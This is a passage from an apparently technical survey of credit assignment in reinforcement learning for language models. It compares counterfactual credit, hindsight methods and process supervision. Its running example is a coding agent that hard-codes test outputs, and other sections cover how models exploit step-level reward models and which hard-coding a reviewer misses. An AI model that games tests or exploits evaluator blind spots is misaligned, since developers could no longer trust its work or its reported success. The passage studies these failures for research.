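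Setlur and colleagues trained a verifier to predict the prover's progress, so most of the sampling again happens before the main training run. This raised test accuracy by more than 7% compared with a reward model for outcomes, and needed about a sixth of the samples. The smallest prover they tried worked best, even for a larger model.

If the developer chooses a prover that never hard-codes, hard-coding can still earn credit, but at a later step. When the agent has only decided to hard-code, this prover ignores the plan and tries to fix the bug honestly, so its chance of success stays at 0.5 and the decision gets 0 credit. Once the hard-coded patch is in place, the prover may only need to submit it, which would raise its chance to 0.9 and give the step that added the patch a credit of +0.4.

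Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove the general result that if the exact advantages of any policy $\mu$ serve as the reward, the best policy is the same as under the original reward. This holds because the advantages of $\mu$, summed over an attempt by another policy $\pi$, have an expected total of $\pi$'s expected reward minus $\mu$'s, and $\mu$'s expected reward does not depend on $\pi$. They also prove that action values lack this guarantee when the state values are not subtracted, using an example where rewarding them loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

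### Default actions and hindsight

Older methods came from teams of agents that share one reward. A *difference reward* compares the team's reward with what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action $c_i$ while the others' actions $u_{-i}$ stayed the same:

$$D_i = r(s,u) - r(s,(u_{-i},c_i)).$$

This takes one extra simulation per agent, and somebody has to choose the default. If the coding agent's default is an honest fix, hard-coding gets +0.4 and an honest fix gets 0. If the default is to submit nothing, hard-coding gets 0.9 and an honest fix gets 0.5, so hard-coding still gets 0.4 more.

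Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replaced the default with an average over the agent's own possible actions. Their method, COMA, computes

$$A_i(s,u) = Q(s,u) - \sum_{u'_i} \pi_i(u'_i \mid \tau_i)\,Q(s,(u_{-i},u'_i)),$$

where $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. One pass through a central value network gives the $Q$-values for all of an agent's actions, so COMA needs no extra simulations, though it does need that network. The subtracted average contributes zero to the expected gradient. In the combat tasks from the game StarCraft on which they tested it, the agents had short lists of possible actions. A sentence of reasoning has far too many alternatives to list, so methods for language models have to sample them or remove the step altogether.

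*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies removal to teams of language models. When one model writes reasoning for another to use, the first model's credit is the reward the two earn together minus the reward the second earns alone. This requires an extra run without the first model.

*Hindsight* methods start from finished attempts. *GraphHCA* (2026) traces one of them, hindsight credit assignment, to 2019 work by Harutyunyan and colleagues. The method compares how likely an action was, given what happened later, with how likely it was overall. The coding agent hard-codes in 20% of all attempts but in 31% of those that pass (18 of every 58). The ratio is 1.55, so hard-coding is associated with passing.

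COCOA, a contribution-analysis method from 2023, expresses the same comparison in terms of the rewarding event $U'$. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its formula as

$$\frac{P^{\pi}(U' \mid s,a)}{P^{\pi}(U' \mid s)} - 1.$$

If $U'$ is passing the tests, hard-coding gets a credit of 0.9/0.58 − 1 = +0.55, the honest fix gets −0.14 and the idle remark gets 0. Multiplying these by the overall chance of passing, 0.58, gives the earlier values of +0.32 for hard-coding and −0.08 for the honest fix.

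The choice of $U'$ matters a great deal for language models. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) notes that COCOA reduces spurious credit by using a representation of the rewarding event instead of the rewarding state. A language model's final state is the whole transcript, including the idle remark. The agent could not have reached that exact transcript without writing the remark, so a method that credits steps for leading to that state would give the remark positive credit.

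Hindsight methods need fewer continuations, but they require a learned model of these probabilities, and errors in the model cause errors in credit. They also have to separate an action's effect from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addressed this by using information from later in the attempt to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, and gave conditions under which the estimate stays unbiased.

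### Long agent tasks

Sampling continuations becomes much less practical when an agent takes a hundred actions. Files, databases and web pages may have to be restored for each continuation, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) recounts that this kind of Monte Carlo sampling has been used for agents, but several methods from 2026 try to avoid it.

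*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model review the finished attempt and refine the estimated value of each action. Another method, C3, replaces one turn with a default, and a language model estimates how the rest would have gone. Zhang warns that the counterfactuals from both methods depend on the model that estimates them. Knowing that an attempt succeeded does not show whether an action contributed or the attempt was lucky, and in C3, changing the default or the estimating model changes the quantity being estimated. If the estimating model wrongly predicted that hard-coded patches usually fail, it would give hard-coding too little credit, but training could not rely on that error to discourage hard-coding.

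Other methods use the attempts that training has already produced and adjust how much weight they give to a comparison between steps. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weights a step's own credit by how much of the variation in results comes from the chosen action rather than from what happens afterwards. For the coding agent, the choice of route accounts for only about 11% of the variance in test results, so a weight based on that ratio would leave most of the credit at the level of the whole attempt. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the mix of step-level and whole-attempt credit according to how improbable the model's own response was.

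Both report better success rates on benchmarks such as simulated household tasks and online shopping, with little overhead. These benchmarks measure success by their own reward, so the results are evidence of more efficient learning but not much evidence about exploits.

### Whether outcome scores contain enough information

If counterfactual credit can be computed from outcomes, separate scores for each step may be unnecessary. Jia and colleagues support a version of this. They compare two datasets of attempts with $H$ steps each, one with a true reward for every step and one with only the total. From the second, a learner can fit step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

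$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}.$$

The left side is the error in the policy's expected reward when computed from the fitted rewards. $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of attempts, and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often $\pi$ takes that action in that state to how often the policy that collected the data did.

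The result is surprising because errors in the fitted step rewards could cancel in the data but not under a new policy. The proof rules out most such cancellation by looking at states that many attempts pass through. In the theorem's setting, what comes after a state depends only on that state, so if errors before or after a common state varied a lot, they could not cancel consistently, and the totals would fit badly. Large hidden errors can therefore occur only in rarely visited states, and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ limits how often a new policy can visit them.

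Outcome supervision is thus statistically no harder than process supervision *up to polynomial factors in the horizon*, a qualification missing from Jia and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. These factors can be large, since attempts ten times as long require a thousand times as many attempts to keep the bound fixed. The guarantee is also for data collected in advance, whereas reinforcement learning keeps producing new attempts. When Jia and colleagues apply their analysis to preference training, they note that the last state in token-by-token text contains the whole attempt. Covering the states then means covering complete attempts, which is much harder.

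For safety, the important assumption is that both datasets come from the same true reward. Under that assumption, process supervision only reveals the individual step rewards whose total the learner already sees. A reviewer who rejects hard-coding changes the step rewards, and therefore the total. If the totals depend only on whether the visible tests passed, step rewards fitted to them will favour hard-coding too, however much data there is. So the theorem doesn't imply that reviewing steps is pointless.

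It does suggest that the number of scores matters less than what the reviewer takes into account. A reviewer who reads a whole attempt and gives it one mark, with a deduction for hard-coding, could in principle teach the same objective as one who marks every step, but only if the data include hard-coding. If the collecting policy hard-codes 20% of the time, a policy that always does so has a ratio of 5 at that decision. If the collecting policy hard-codes in only one attempt in 10,000, the ratio is 10,000. There is no guarantee for an exploit that never appears in the data.

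### Shared weights and constant dispositions

Even exact credit attaches to text or actions, while the update changes parameters that the model uses everywhere. Take the idle remark $b$ in its context $c$. After a small update with learning rate $\eta$, its log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(b \mid c) \approx \eta \sum_t A_t\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log\pi(b \mid c),\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big\rangle.$$

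The remark's own term is zero because its advantage is zero, but the other terms can still change its probability. If the gradients have length 1 and the remark's gradient has an inner product of 0.2 with that of the decision to hard-code, that decision adds $0.32 \times 0.2 = 0.064$ times the learning rate. The remark becomes more likely even though it got no credit. If the inner product were negative, the remark would become less likely.

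The theory in *Rewarding Progress* excludes this effect by giving every pair of prefix and step its own parameter. COMA's agents share one network, so updating it with one agent's credit also changes the others. The experiments with VinePPO and progress rewards mainly measured accuracy, so they don't show how large these side effects are in language models. Withholding credit from idle reasoning also doesn't train the model to stop producing it.

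Counterfactual credit also cannot isolate a disposition that is present at every step. If the agent always looks for weaknesses in the tests, every continuation comes from an agent that does this, so the disposition affects both values subtracted to compute a step's credit. In the simplest case, the agent hard-codes every time. Hard-coding is then its average behaviour, so the advantage of hard-coding is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

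Training can change a disposition even without a contrast. If looking for weaknesses makes hard-coding more likely, and the agent still sometimes fixes bugs honestly, each update towards hard-coding can strengthen that disposition through the shared weights. A prover or default action without the disposition could supply a contrast, but only where the two agents would earn different rewards. If an agent that writes honest fixes in order to pass training and one that wants working software both pass half the time, the difference in their average reward is 0.

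### Contribution to a trusted reward

VinePPO optimises whatever reward it is given, so the developer could give it a better one. Suppose a trusted audit assigns a reward of 1 if the software works and 0 otherwise. Honest fixes that pass the tests do work, and hard-coded ones never do. The expected reward at the start is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The honest choice gets +0.10, hard-coding gets −0.40 and the idle remark still gets 0.

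The audit reverses the preference. An outcome reward based on it would also favour honest fixes, with the same averages as counterfactual credit: +0.10 for honest fixes and −0.40 for hard-coding. But the outcome reward would give −0.40 even to a correct diagnosis in a hard-coded attempt, while counterfactual credit would assign the penalty to the decision to hard-code. Accurate credit is therefore worth more once the reward is trustworthy. Counterfactual credit would still reinforce reward-motivated compliance by +0.10, as much as an honest fix written for better reasons.

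The audit could also deduct reward if the agent actually copies customer data. The remark about copying it would then get negative credit to the extent that it makes copying more likely. But if the remark leads to copying in one continuation out of 100, a sample of nine continuations would include copying only about 9% of the time.

The main obstacle is the number of audits required. With nine continuations from each of ten points, one attempt needs 90 audits instead of one. That is practical for an automatic checker but not for an expert who spends an hour on each patch. The developer could run a limited number of audits and train a model to predict the rest, much as *Math-Shepherd* does with answer checks, but the agent's credit would then come from the model's predictions rather than from the audit.

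## Step approval: rewarding reasoning that an evaluator endorses

A developer can have a reviewer judge a coding agent's steps instead of auditing its finished patches. The reviewer reads the agent's diagnosis, its remark about customer data and its decision to hard-code, and marks each as acceptable or not, without waiting to see whether the tests pass. Training on these marks is called *process supervision*, and training on results is called *outcome supervision*. Unlike counterfactual credit, the reviewer's marks can penalise a step that helps to pass flawed tests, because they don't depend on the test results.

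### From steps to scores

Before steps can be scored, someone has to decide where each one ends. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to write each step on a new line. Most models don't do this. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that blank lines, the usual marker, split some solutions into fragments without a complete thought and left others as long paragraphs containing several thoughts. They had a language model move the breaks. According to Liu and colleagues, other systems merge neighbouring steps or place breaks based on the model's confidence. The placement matters because each step gets one score. If the agent's correct diagnosis and its decision to hard-code fall within the same step, the reviewer has to approve both or reject both.

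Lightman and colleagues had people mark a step as positive if it was correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moved towards the solution. A step that met every condition except progress was neutral, and anything else was negative. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark only the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Steps after a mistake are hard to label because they can follow correctly from a false premise, and Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake.

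People cannot label every step of a training run, so developers train a process reward model to imitate them. Given a problem $p$ and the steps so far, the model outputs an estimated probability that the latest step is correct,

$$r_i = R_\phi(p, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_i),$$

and training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a step that the labeller approved and 0 for one that the labeller rejected. Giving a score of 0.9 to an approved step adds about 0.11 to this sum, while giving 0.9 to a rejected step adds 2.30.

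Developers can use a process reward model's scores to select one of many solutions written by a fixed model. Lightman and colleagues rank solutions by the product $\prod_i r_i$, the estimated probability that every step is correct. Developers can also use the scores to train the model that writes the solutions, for instance as step-level rewards in the variant of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*. Uesato and colleagues instead trained their model to imitate solutions built one step at a time. The model generated 96 candidates for each step, the process reward model chose the best, and the solution continued from there until it reached an answer or 15 steps. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

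### The argument that this is safer

Both teams cite a safety argument from *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*, an essay Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) wrote for the research organisation Ought. Its first premise is that measurable results are proxies. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so training relies on measures of whether things seem good. The second premise is that a sufficiently capable system will raise the measure without doing the job wherever that is easier. Hard-coding the tests is a small example, but Stuhlmüller and Byun worry about compromised sensors and corrupted institutions.

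Their third premise is that people can often judge work without seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though no telescope like it had been launched before. Stuhlmüller and Byun conclude that if training rewards steps on grounds like these, it no longer has to use the result as a proxy for good reasoning, and a system gains nothing by corrupting the measure of the result. They call this "safety by construction". Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards a chain of reasoning that people endorse.

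The premises about results seem fairly secure, and reward hacks that developers have seen in coding environments illustrate both. The premise about judging steps is harder to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip layouts. A developer can reward a system for low power consumption and small area without knowing how to design a chip, but reviewing individual design decisions takes detailed expertise.

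The words "directly rewards" also make the conclusion stronger than the premises support. Under process supervision, the reward is an evaluator's opinion of a step, or a trained model's prediction of that opinion, so it is another proxy. It may well be a better proxy than the test result, since a bad step then has to look good to somebody who reads it to be rewarded.

Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted to build systems from small parts with clear roles, such as one that turns questions into searches and another that extracts passages, and to limit the amount of computation that nobody can interpret. A single large language model that writes out its steps doesn't fit this description. Uesato and colleagues caution that such a model may do most of its reasoning inside the network, and that its written steps need not represent that reasoning. They add that this caution applies especially where a model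 might deceive.

Uesato and colleagues also argue that step approval can remove an incentive to tamper with users' preferences. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If an evaluator instead scores each action separately, a later change in the users' preferences doesn't raise the score of the action that caused it. The assistant might still influence its users, but training would not favour an action for that effect. This holds only if an action's credit excludes the scores of later actions. The step-level variant of GRPO includes them, so it would lose this protection.

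Even if the argument is sound, developers may not stay with the method. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training the whole system for the result can almost always do better on any single metric. They hoped that process-based systems would resist the pressure to train this way, because an evaluator inside the system would reject changes that made its parts harder to understand. A reader of the essay asked why anyone under pressure to improve the metric would build in such a check. Developments since 2022 seem to support the reader's doubt, at least for mathematical and programming tasks, where outcome rewards drove the rise of reasoning models. Liu and colleagues report that process reward models often help more than outcome-based ones in selection and search, but have no clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better.

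### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 solutions with right answers from each model, to measure how often such solutions contained at least one wrong step. In one of these solutions, the model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still reached the correct total of 12 masks in two days.

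Every model in the table wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The system then chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. An *outcome reward model* learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer.

| Training | Choice among solutions | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
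| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then scores from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, rewarding right answers and imitating human solutions led to almost the same rate of wrong answers, but when right answers were rewarded, a larger share of the correct answers had faulty reasoning. The size of this gap is uncertain. The share was 7.9% with rewards and 4.8% with imitation if both raters must agree on a mistake, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

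The outcome reward model in the table did surprisingly well. It was trained without labels for individual steps, yet its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the actual results only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to a wrong answer. That would matter for the coding agent, where hard-coding makes the tests more likely to pass, so a model trained to predict test results would probably give it a high score.

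Lightman and colleagues tested models built from GPT-4 on MATH, a harder set of problems. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and the process reward model chose one, which had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, its choice was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team repeated the comparison with small models trained on the same solutions, labelled by the large process reward model, and process supervision again performed better.

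Lightman and colleagues call this a negative "alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. But they deliberately didn't train the model that wrote the solutions. They only selected among its solutions, which leaves the model unchanged and can only return something it already writes. In training, a small preference for a particular kind of step compounds, because each round makes that step more common. The study also graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so it shows that step labels help to find right answers, but not whether training on those labels would produce better reasoning.

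### Right answers by the wrong route

On harder problems, a correct final answer is weaker evidence that the model's reasoning was sound. Zheng and colleagues had experts examine solutions with correct final answers from twelve openly available models. The share with a faulty step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on one set of Olympiad-level problems and 51.8% on another.

Newer models have the problem too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that reach the correct answer by guessing, enumeration or numerical search instead of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. They collected 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and used three language models as judges. The judges found shortcuts in 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model,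 with GPT-5.5 at 21%. Across all answers, right or wrong, the shortcut rate rose from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a shortcut, but a number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves the answer correct, and plenty of mathematicians would accept the solution. Whether the method is objectionable depends on what the examiner wanted to test.

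The same example shows a weakness in step-by-step checking. Every step of the search is correct, so a reviewer who checks only whether each step is right will approve them all. Ren and colleagues make this point about shortcuts in general. A reviewer of the coding agent has the same difficulty. Reading the test file is ordinary, and a function that returns the right output for a listed date is correct for that date. To reject the patch, the reviewer has to know that the developer wanted a function that also works for other dates.

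In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to train such shortcuts away. A "miracle step" is a jump to the correct result without a valid derivation. To find out where these jumps come from, they made a model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, and for 63% of those where it had reached the right answer with other flaws in its reasoning. This suggests that the model often remembers the answer and jumps to it when the derivation fails, though they note that the evidence is correlational.

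Their remedy is a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one problem. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the rubric. It may require a solution to check that a divisor isn't zero, for example, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. A smaller model reads the whole solution and scores it from 0 to 10 against the rubric. Mang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on this score instead of the outcome reward. Compared with training on right answers, this reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and failures to check conditions from 232 to 113. On the AIME 2024 competition, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and sound rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

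This is better evidence than selection experiments can give, because the reward changed the model's own reasoning. The weak point is the measurement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the smaller judge and decided which final solutions were sound, so a blind spot could have affected all three stages. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with those of human experts and found good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model, which makes a large error less likely.

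The rubric reward gives one score for the whole solution, so it isn't a step-level reward. Yet it was better at recognising right answers with flawed reasoning than the process reward model that Mang and colleagues tried, scoring 0.69 against 0.38 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the evaluator looks for rather than how many scores it gives. Mang and colleagues suggest that rubrics could also work against hard-coded test outputs, but they tested only mathematics.

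A developer who rewards only approved steps could have few honest successes to reinforce if the model often cannot solve problems in the intended way. Ren and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they changed models' instructions rather than their training. They gave three models instructions against shortcuts and permission to give up. In the strictest version, shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% of answers, but correct answers reached by sound reasoning also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems.

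### Approval and the three kinds of unintended reasoning

Suppose a reviewer gives the coding agent 1 for each step she endorses and 0 for each step she rejects, and these scores replace the test result. Each step's credit depends only on its own score. She endorses honest fixes and rejects hard-coding. The agent still chooses an honest fix 80% of the time, so the average score for the choice of route is 0.8. An honest fix has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, and hard-coding has an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Suppose also that the agent writes the remark about copying customer data in one attempt out of ten, and writes something harmless there in the other nine.

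| Step | Exact credit from the tests | Credit from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an honest fix | −0.08 | +0.2 |
| Choosing to hard-code | +0.32 | −0.8 |
| Idle remark about copying customer data | 0 | −0.9 |
| Choosing an honest fix only to pass training, motive unwritten | −0.08 | +0.2 |

Step approval favours the honest fix instead of the exploit, at least while the exploit is visible. It also discourages the idle remark. An honest fix motivated by reward gets the same +0.2 as any other, because its steps look just as correct. The reviewer can reject a motive only if it is written down. Otherwise, approval strengthens the honest behaviour together with whatever produced it.

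Few developers would drop the tests altogether, because a patch can look right and still fail. If approval of the chosen route adds $w$ to the test result, it works like the earlier bonus for honest fixes, and with a perfect reviewer $w$ has to exceed 0.4. Ren and colleagues found that their panel of judges, compared with human experts, wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions and missed 39% of the shortcuts. A code reviewer with those error rates would endorse 83% of honest fixes and 39% of hard-coded ones, so the condition becomes $0.5 + 0.83w > 0.9 + 0.39w$, or $w > 0.91$. A mediocre reviewer can still make honest fixes score higher, but only if her approval counts for about as much as the tests and the agent doesn't learn which kinds of hard-coding she overlooks.

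Approval also doesn't reliably indicate whether a step caused the answer. The coding agent's correct diagnosis may read well and contribute to the fix, but its decision to hard-code reads badly even though it contributes a great deal. If the agent settles on a patch early and then adds a clear explanation of the fault, approval would reward the explanation, while counterfactual credit would give it zero because it didn't affect the patch.

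This gap complicates the results of rubric training. A model that remembers an answer can satisfy a rubric by deriving the answer properly, or by writing a plausible derivation that ends at the remembered answer. Mang and colleagues found that mistakes with no effect on the final answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions that leave more room for small slips. They may be right, but the same rise would appear if some answers no longer depended on the steps written before them. Counts of flawed solutions can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

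### What it takes to judge every step

Researchers measure other evaluators against human judgement, which is slow and uneven. Lightman and colleagues collected almost 1.1 million step labels and kept about 800,000, after removing quality checks and steps that labellers could not finish. To qualify, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level expertise, but even they hesitated until they could consult reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution, and up to two more were added if the three disagreed. The team discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. The benchmark therefore leaves out many of the cases that people find hardest to judge.

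At this scale, people can label only a sample of the steps. If the coding agent makes 100,000 attempts of 50 steps each, it produces 5 million steps. At a minute per step, reviewing them all would take one person about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work.

Step labels are more useful when the solutions to be labelled are chosen well. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that had wrong answers, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a small-scale simulation, a similar scheme made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones. The scheme is poorly suited to catching exploits, though, because it selects convincing solutions that fail. A hard-coded patch passes the tests, so reviewers would seldom see it.

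Cheaper labels come from continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, or from a language model that reads the solution and looks for mistakes. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares both with human labels on *ProcessBench*, where an evaluator must find the first faulty step or recognise that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the evaluator's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones, so an evaluator that approves everything scores zero. Process reward models trained on 860,000 solutions scored 40.1 with labels from continuations and 46.5 with labels from a model judge. A model trained on 264,000 solutions with human labels scored 56.5.

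Labels from continuations do worst because they measure whether the model can still reach the right answer, which it sometimes does despite a mistake. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept only the solutions where the continuations and the model judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% of the data in their initial test. They used this filter for the process reward models they released. The table gives these models' overall scores and their accuracy on the solutions that matter most here, those with a right answer and a faulty step. Suitably prompted language models can also judge steps without special training.

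| Evaluator | Overall score | Faulty steps found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, *Math-Shepherd* labels | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Process reward model, human labels | 56.5 | 38.2% |
| Process reward model, filtered labels, 7 billion parameters | 73.5 | 53.9% |
| Process reward model, filtered labels, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 61.9 | not reported |
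| o1-mini with instructions | 87.9 | not reported |

Even the best of these process reward models missed about two in five of the faulty steps behind right answers. All the evaluators date from 2024 or early 2025, and o1-mini's lead suggests that newer reasoning models would do better. But good step labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) improved on an ordinary process reward model in a like-for-like comparison. The older 7-billion-parameter model from Zhang and colleagues, which had far more step labels, still had the best overall result on the benchmark.

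Some process reward models have come to judge results instead of reasoning. Four openly available ones gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning the models by how well they select correct answers. In their comparison, models trained on labels from continuations were the best at selecting answers and the worst at detecting errors. A developer who wants to discourage exploits should therefore not choose an evaluator by how well it selects correct answers, which is the measure Lightman and colleagues used.

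Other steps are hard to judge because their value only becomes clear later. The coding agent might undo a recent change to see whether the bug disappears, or add a line that makes the program crash at a useful point. Either could look harmful to a reviewer who doesn't see what the agent learns from it. Steps can also look fine individually but make little progress together. In an early phase of their labelling, Lightman and colleagues let solutions continue from any step that a labeller had accepted. Many got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made "frustratingly slow progress".

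Small error rates add up over a long attempt. Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. The chance that a sound attempt of 50 steps contains at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

If one flag is enough to reject an attempt, the developer discards 64% of the sound ones. To keep that loss below 5%, the evaluator would need a false-flag rate of about 0.1% per step. For comparison, o1-mini wrongly flagged 8.3% of the sound solutions in the hardest part of *ProcessBench*. Those solutions average 7.4 steps, so the rate is about 1.2% per step if the errors are spread evenly. At that rate, 44% of sound 50-step attempts would contain a false flag.

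The flags are even less informative when exploits are rare. Suppose one attempt in 100 contains a single exploiting step, and the evaluator catches 90% of such steps while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 attempts, it flags about 96 of the 100 with an exploit and about 6,300 of the 9,900 without one. Only 1.5% of the flagged attempts contain an exploit.

The damage is smaller if a flag removes only the flagged step's reward. A sound attempt of 50 steps then receives one wrong penalty on average. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many attempts, but systematic ones don't. If the evaluator always rejects a sound but unusual way of finding bugs, the agent learns to avoid that method, and if the evaluator always approves a certain disguised form of hard-coding, training reinforces it every time.

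## How models exploit step-level rewards

Benchmarks such as *ProcessBench* test an evaluator on solutions by models that never trained on its scores. When a developer uses those scores as a reward, the model learns to produce more of whatever the evaluator overrates, so the benchmark error rate no longer reliably predicts how often the evaluator will be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator gives genuine steps 0.6 on average but gives 0.9 to one kind of empty remark, which the agent writes once in 1,000 steps. The mistake would barely affect the evaluator's measured accuracy on a sample of the agent's work. In an idealised version of policy-gradient training, each update multiplies the odds of the remark by $e^{0.3\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and 0.3 is the difference in score. With $\eta = 1$, the odds grow by 35% per update, and after 23 updates the agent writes the remark about half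 the time. The evaluator hasn't changed, but its error rate on the agent's current work has risen from 0.1% to about 50%.

### Adding up step scores

The simplest way to train on step scores is to maximise their sum. This rewards padding, as the bonus of 0.1 per approved step did for the coding agent. Liu and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues (2024) among the studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps to their maths solutions without getting more answers right. Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. One caps each step's score. If the cap is zero, padding adds no reward, but a positive cap only reduces the reward for padding. The other replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel when summed, as they do in potential-based shaping. Neither remedy uses the final result, so they don't reintroduce the flaws of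 an outcome reward, but they also don't correct the evaluator's mistakes.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, examined the problem more closely. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, then used its scores to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. The usual formula credits a step with its own score and all later ones:

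$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t} r_i\Big].$$

With this formula, training collapsed at the 25th update. By update 80, the model's average score on five maths benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. It had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use, ending with an instruction to add up the results, but never calculated anything.

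A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the evaluator gives planning steps 0.8, correct calculations 0.5 and wrong calculations −0.6, with no discounting and no baseline. In a failed attempt, the credit for each step would be:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planning step | 0.8 | +1.5 | −0.6 |
| Second planning step | 0.8 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
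| Correct calculation | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The sum makes planning more likely even though the attempt failed, and makes both calculations less likely, including the correct one.

The last column uses the remedy that Cheng and colleagues call PURE. Developers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, and PURE applies the same rule to training. If $w$ is the worst step of $n$, the credit for step $t$ is

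$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

In practice they approximate this by giving low scores much more weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

The rest of the training code then adds up the $r_i^{*}$ as before.

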